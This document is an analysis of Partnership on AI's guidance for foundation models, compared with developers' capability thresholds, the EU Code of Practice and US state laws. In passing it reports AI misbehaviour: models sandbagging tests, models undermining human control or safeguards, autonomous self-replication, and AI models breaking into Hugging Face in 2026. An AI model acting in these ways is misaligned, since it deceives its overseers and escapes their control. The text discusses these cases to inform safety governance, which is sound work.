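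The other model, Birch, is far better than all others at law, languages and history. Its company trained it with ten times as much effective computing power as any earlier model. Thorough tests find that it gives no significant help with weapons, has no unusual skill at hacking and has no other capability close to a threshold. This combination is possible but somewhat unlikely, because a model with such a lead would probably be good at hacking too.

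PAI would class Birch as a frontier model because of both its abilities and its scale. All 22 guidelines would apply if the company offered it through an API. The company would write a pre-systems card before starting, try a limited release first and assess the effect on jobs, which seems sensible for a model that might replace many translators. PAI would also advise the company not to publish the weights at first.

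Under the developers' frameworks, Birch would need no safeguards beyond the usual ones, though its novelty would still call for some analysis and testing. Anthropic would have to publish a risk analysis when it released a model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed, and Google DeepMind's 2024 schedule would have required extra tests as computing power increased. But without a dangerous result, neither company would have to do more than investigate and report.

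| Model and release | PAI's guidance | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, API | The usual 19 guidelines for an Advanced model | Release only with strong protection against biological misuse |
| Alder, published weights | 19 guidelines and no advice to wait | Do not publish |
| Birch, API | 22 guidelines, with a limited release first | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| Birch, published weights | Start with restricted access | Publish if hostile fine-tuning doesn't bring it to a threshold |

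The thresholds are stricter for Alder, and PAI is stricter for Birch.

PAI's answer for Alder is hard to defend, because a biological attack is no less harmful when the attacker used an average model. PAI could fix this by adding a question about weapons to its frontier category, but it would have to reword the existing one, since almost any capable chatbot "could" facilitate an attack. A better question would be whether the model gives significant help that people could not have got from the tools available in a fixed year.

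The answer for Birch is less obvious, because it depends on how much the company can trust its tests.

### The case for a relative category

A clean test result is less reassuring for a model that is far ahead of the rest. As an invented example, suppose that before testing, a model like Birch has a 10% chance of having a serious dangerous ability, and a model much like those already in use has a 1% chance. Suppose also that the tests detect such an ability 70% of the time and never give a false alarm. If both models pass, the remaining chance is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.90), or about 3.2%, for the model like Birch and 0.003 ÷ (0.003 + 0.99), or about 0.3%, for the other.

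The same results on the same tests therefore leave about ten times as much risk in the novel model. A limited release makes sense here even though nobody has found anything wrong. This argument wouldn't apply if the tests were perfect, but developers admit that theirs are far from perfect.

A company also can't write a threshold for a danger it hasn't thought of, and even a known danger may take time to get one. Google DeepMind's first framework focused on people misusing models and left systems that act against humans for future work. DeepMind added an approach to this risk in February 2025. A company that relied only on the first version would have had no threshold for a model that deliberately undermined human control, however strong the evidence.

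OpenAI partly deals with this through "research categories", which are areas that could pose severe risks but don't yet meet its criteria for thresholds. In April 2025 they included nuclear and radiological risks, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The list is useful, but it can only include dangers someone has already thought of, while PAI's frontier category applies to a new model even if no one has identified a specific danger.

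### The case for a fixed threshold

The obvious objection to PAI's frontier category is that it relaxes as the field advances, so a company that catches up with the leader faces fewer guidelines than the leader did.

Whether this is bad depends on the danger. It is reasonable to relax precautions against unknown dangers over time. If millions of people use a certain kind of model for a year and no new kind of harm appears, that is some evidence of its safety, and the next model of that kind needs less caution.

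This reasoning works badly for rare disasters. If a kind of model created a 2% chance of an engineered pandemic each year, there would still be a 98% chance of no such pandemic in the first year, so a quiet year is very weak evidence of safety. Every additional company that offers the ability also gives an attacker another set of safeguards to try. Precautions against biological weapons should therefore stay in place when the ability becomes common, but nothing in PAI's category ensures this. The main counterargument, based on marginal risk, is that one company's filters will prevent little if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, but that is mostly a reason to be careful about releasing the first such model.

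Companies can also relax fixed thresholds by rewriting them. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help) into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and speed up preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify its next level of protection.

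That may well have been the right decision, but Anthropic had to make it and explain it. Its board has to approve changes to the policy, and the company publishes a list of them, so critics can object. PAI's category, by contrast, relaxes whenever competitors catch up, without anyone deciding that the danger has fallen.

A fixed threshold also makes a danger harder to overlook, but it doesn't guarantee a firm response. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing, so the company can measure a dangerous ability against a fixed standard and still choose to accept the danger, partly because of its rivals.

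For these reasons, it would be best to use a model's novelty to decide how thoroughly to test it and how slowly to release it, and its measured abilities to decide which safeguards it needs. Developers already use novelty this way to some extent when they schedule extra tests for more capable models. They could also adopt PAI's limited release for models that pass every test but are far more advanced than existing ones.

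A provider that follows PAI's guidance could add thresholds without changing anything else. PAI already wants it to set up a process that defines when not to release a model, and the thresholds could be part of that process. Alder's company would then have a reason to keep the weights private, which PAI's own list doesn't provide.

### Did PAI move towards thresholds in 2024?

PAI moved towards thresholds mainly in its wording. In its 2024 work on open models, it linked staged release to two abilities, self-learning and acting directly in the real world, and called them "capability thresholds". This was a real step, because a threshold names an ability and attaches a consequence to it.

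But PAI did not say how much of either ability a model needs, or how to test for it, so its wording might cover a model that books restaurant tables. A model reached Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold for autonomy if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. That description is specific enough for a tester to build an exercise around.

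The change was also incomplete, because Partnership on AI kept all four of its criteria in the two checklists for frontier models, and three of them still compare a model with the current state of the art. One of the three is about a specific ability, self-learning, but a model meets it only if its self-learning exceeds that of "current AI systems", so the criterion gets harder to meet as other models improve.

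PAI's choice of abilities was unusual because it left out the weapons and hacking skills that developers' thresholds concentrate on. In the same year that Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, PAI treated a model's ability to act as a reason for caution. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that PAI was right. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face needed hacking skills as well as the ability to act, and PAI's 2024 thresholds covered only the ability to act.

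## Has it changed what companies do or what laws require?

There is little public evidence that any company uses PAI's guidance. A general web search found no company that says it has adopted the guidance or pledged to follow it. The OECD, an international economic organisation, keeps a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and PAI's entry there has no recorded use cases. That is weak evidence that companies don't use the guidance, since they gain little by filling in the catalogue. A company might also cite the guidance deep in a technical document, or follow parts of it without mentioning it.

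There is no known published pre-systems card either. One would be good evidence that a company had used the guidance, because the company would have little other reason to choose that name. But PAI doesn't ask providers to publish the card, so companies may have written some and kept them private.

### Praise without pledges

The Partnership on AI (PAI) website quotes ten supporters, including people from Google, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. These are probably the "10+ endorsements" in its annual report. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, praised PAI's leadership as companies like Meta worked out how to release open and closed models. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called the guidance unique in its depth and scope. None of the ten promised that their organisation would follow any of the practices.

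PAI has obtained more from companies through its synthetic media framework than through this guidance. Supporters of the framework submit case studies of their work. In one, the authentication company Truepic describes a project with Microsoft that documented more than 500 attacks in Ukraine. The same collection includes Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*.

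PAI promised yearly case examples for the model guidance, but said they might take the form of analysis instead. No case examples have appeared, and the closest thing to an analysis is a pair of progress reports.

### PAI's progress reports

The first report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, 2025), examined what providers disclose after releasing a model. It looked at four practices: sharing information about usage, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and rule violations, and sharing user feedback. Providers collected some of this information but generally didn't share it. For example, those that sold API access watched for abuse but rarely published summaries of what they found.

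Pratt and Tanjaya thought companies had reasons to withhold information. Disclosure can reveal trade secrets or attract legal trouble, and nobody had agreed on who should report what. A provider may not have the data, because the company that built the application holds it.

The second report, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), came out in April 2026. The same two authors reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports about 13 providers. They split the four practices into 19 activities, as Smith explains in *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The leading providers had made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the rest. The other providers had made only limited progress on reporting incidents. Their progress on usage information is unclear, because Partnership on AI rates it as limited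 in one table and moderate in another.

Some of the gaps are in subjects the guidance covers. Providers had warned about risks to entry-level jobs but not published research on the abuse of workers or on how they source labour. They reported child sexual abuse material, but the public couldn't tell how common most other misuse was.

This report builds on the guidance, so it could count as the yearly analysis PAI promised, but it differs from what PAI first described. PAI originally planned for a group to try the guidance and report on the difficulties, whereas for this report PAI's staff worked from public documents. The report also covers four post-release practices and leaves out most of the 22 guidelines.

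### What the transparency index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a separate project, gives a better idea of how far companies follow PAI's advice on disclosure. This third edition of the yearly index scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator records whether a company discloses a particular fact about its main model, such as how much energy was used in training. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release.

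Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company then saw its scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2024 average was 58, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the change as a decline in transparency. The comparison is shaky because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had added several companies that disclose very little. But some disclosures did stop. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024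 but not in 2025.

Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Apple and Microsoft, which both had staff in PAI's working group, declined to submit one. The table shows how the other working group companies did on subjects that PAI's guidance also covers.

| Company | Sources of training data | Properties of training data | Compute and environment | Usage |
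|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 25% |

PAI's key ingredient list includes computing power and the approach to training data, but Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed none of the nine facts about computing power that the index covers. The companies may still meet PAI's baseline, which is loosely worded and often calls for less detail than the index does.

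PAI's environmental guideline is firmer, since its baseline for these companies' models is to report the environmental effects of developing them. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key environmental information. Meta reported that training its model emitted an estimated 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases, about as much as supplying electricity to 268 American homes for a year.

One of the 12 indicators for data sources covers how a company pays its data workers, where they are and what protections they have. IBM met this and every other indicator about the resources behind its model. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none of the 12. These facts are hard for outsiders to find. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a study of who tests models for bias, environmental harm and similar effects, concludes that only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as content moderation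 labour. The study also found, through interviews, that such disclosures often get low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a regulator.

Anthropic did better on reporting usage because it had published an analysis of a million conversations and a study of the economic tasks people use Claude for. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model.

### Why a high score would not be PAI's doing

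IBM looks like a success for PAI. It hosted the opening workshop, had people on both the steering committee and the working group, and then came first in the index.

The other companies don't fit this pattern. The five working group companies in the table averaged about 50 points, compared with about 35 for the eight companies that had nobody in the group. Without IBM, their average drops to about 38. Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third, had nobody in the group.

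The top three do share a business model, selling mainly to other companies. These customers take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products, so they have reason to ask what is in it. IBM advertises its models on this basis. Its business model seems a more likely explanation for its score than PAI's guidance, although IBM's interest in transparency may also be why it joined the project.

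Changes since the guidance came out don't support a large effect either. The first index was published in October 2023, the same month as the guidance, so it serves as a rough baseline. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Both had helped write the guidance. They might have disclosed even less without it, but there is no way to know.

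There is better evidence that the index itself changed companies' behaviour. When the researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Disclosure about security also improved. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their model weights, although they had made a commitment to the White House on the subject. By the end of the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies had published something, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures that companies made for the index. PAI could look for comparable evidence by asking providers which practices they adopted after reading the guidance.

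### PAI's advice to the EU

PAI also hoped to influence policy. In October 2024, *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024) compared the documentation that eight policy frameworks require for foundation models. According to PAI's announcement, the eight included the EU's AI Act, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and President Biden's executive order on AI. The aim was to keep governments from creating incompatible rules. Three months later President Trump revoked the executive order, which made part of the comparison out of date.

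PAI's most direct attempt concerned the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is the EU's term for foundation models. The AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide these models, and the Code describes one way to fulfil them. On 26 November 2024, Partnership on AI published three pieces of advice for the people writing it:

- Expect to revise the rules as the technology spreads.
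- Tailor them to the type of model and the type of release.
- Extend them to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them.

This was late in the first round of drafting. The first draft was already out, and participants had until noon on 28 November to comment, according to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Two more drafts followed, so PAI's advice could still have influenced the code.

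The final text of the Code shows little sign that PAI's advice influenced it. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced ones. This tailoring follows a division already in the AI Act, which came into force almost four months before PAI gave its advice. The Code sets commitments for model providers but, unlike PAI's 2024 report, has no separate lists for hosting services or application developers. Almost anyone would have pointed out the need for revision.

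Any influence on the Code more plausibly came through people who took part in PAI's work. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was in PAI's working group and praised the guidance at its launch. He later became a vice-chair for the Code, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Markus Anderljung*. Of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs named in the third draft (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues), only Anderljung had been in the working group. Rishi Bommasani, another of the 13, had attended PAI's workshop on open models.

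Either could have brought ideas from PAI. But both had published their own research on how to govern these models, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Without a draft or citation that points to PAI, we can't separate its influence from everyone else's.

### What the EU now requires

The EU published the final Code on 10 July 2025, and the AI Act's duties for providers began on 2 August. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Apple, which both had staff in PAI's working group, are not on the list.

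Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

For the most advanced models, the Code covers much of what PAI asked for. Providers write a safety framework, assess risks throughout development, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A first incident report is due within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, and within ten days for a death. PAI had asked providers to notify regulators about critical incidents but set no deadline.

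The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A provider can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. PAI's baseline has no such exceptions, so PAI's voluntary guidance is stricter on this point as written.

Much of the information goes only to regulators. Providers have to document a model's computing power and its known or estimated energy use, but the Act doesn't make them publish either figure. They do have to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expected this to improve scores in later editions of the index. Any such improvement would be due mostly to the Act.

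### Three American states

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

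SB 53 goes further than PAI on models that stay inside a company. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. PAI's list for closed models doesn't include incident reporting or any report to a government.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

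The table sets some of PAI's guidelines for frontier models against these rules.

| PAI's guideline | European Union | US states |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A safety framework, which goes to the regulator | Published frameworks in California, New York and Illinois |
| Incident reporting | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
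| External evaluation | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Public reporting | A public summary of training data | A public report with each new frontier model in California |
| Pre-systems card | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Labour-market disclosure | No equivalent | No equivalent |

A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but only up to $1 million per violation in California. For a company of that size, the American fines probably matter less than the publicity and the risk of being caught breaking its own framework.

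### Which parts of PAI's design reached the law?

Many of PAI's practices now have legal counterparts, but its method of choosing which practices apply to a model does not. The guidance sorts models by how they compare with the state of the art, and does not use size alone to measure risk. The laws start with the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's threshold is 10^26.

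A numerical limit is easier to enforce than a phrase like "significantly more advanced", but it can miss capable models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed within California's limit, so the state's requirement that developers publish a report with each new frontier model may not cover some of the most capable models on sale.

The laws also differ from PAI's guidance on open weights. PAI advises providers of riskier models to begin with restricted access, but the EU AI Act does not require this. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

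On safety decisions, legislators took more from the companies' own frameworks than from PAI's guidance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they define thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. Several companies were already publishing this, so the law mostly made a voluntary practice mandatory. The text of SB 53 refers to the work of an expert group on frontier models that the state's governor had convened, but it doesn't mention PAI.

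The practices without a legal equivalent are mostly those least related to catastrophic risk. None of these laws requires a developer to pay data workers a living wage, or to warn the public when it expects a model to eliminate jobs. A company can therefore comply with SB 53 while ignoring most of PAI's societal guidelines.

The pre-systems card is different because it concerns severe risks. The closest legal duty is in the AI Act, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold. This can happen before training ends. The notification doesn't have to include the data and testing plans that PAI wanted a company to write down before research began.
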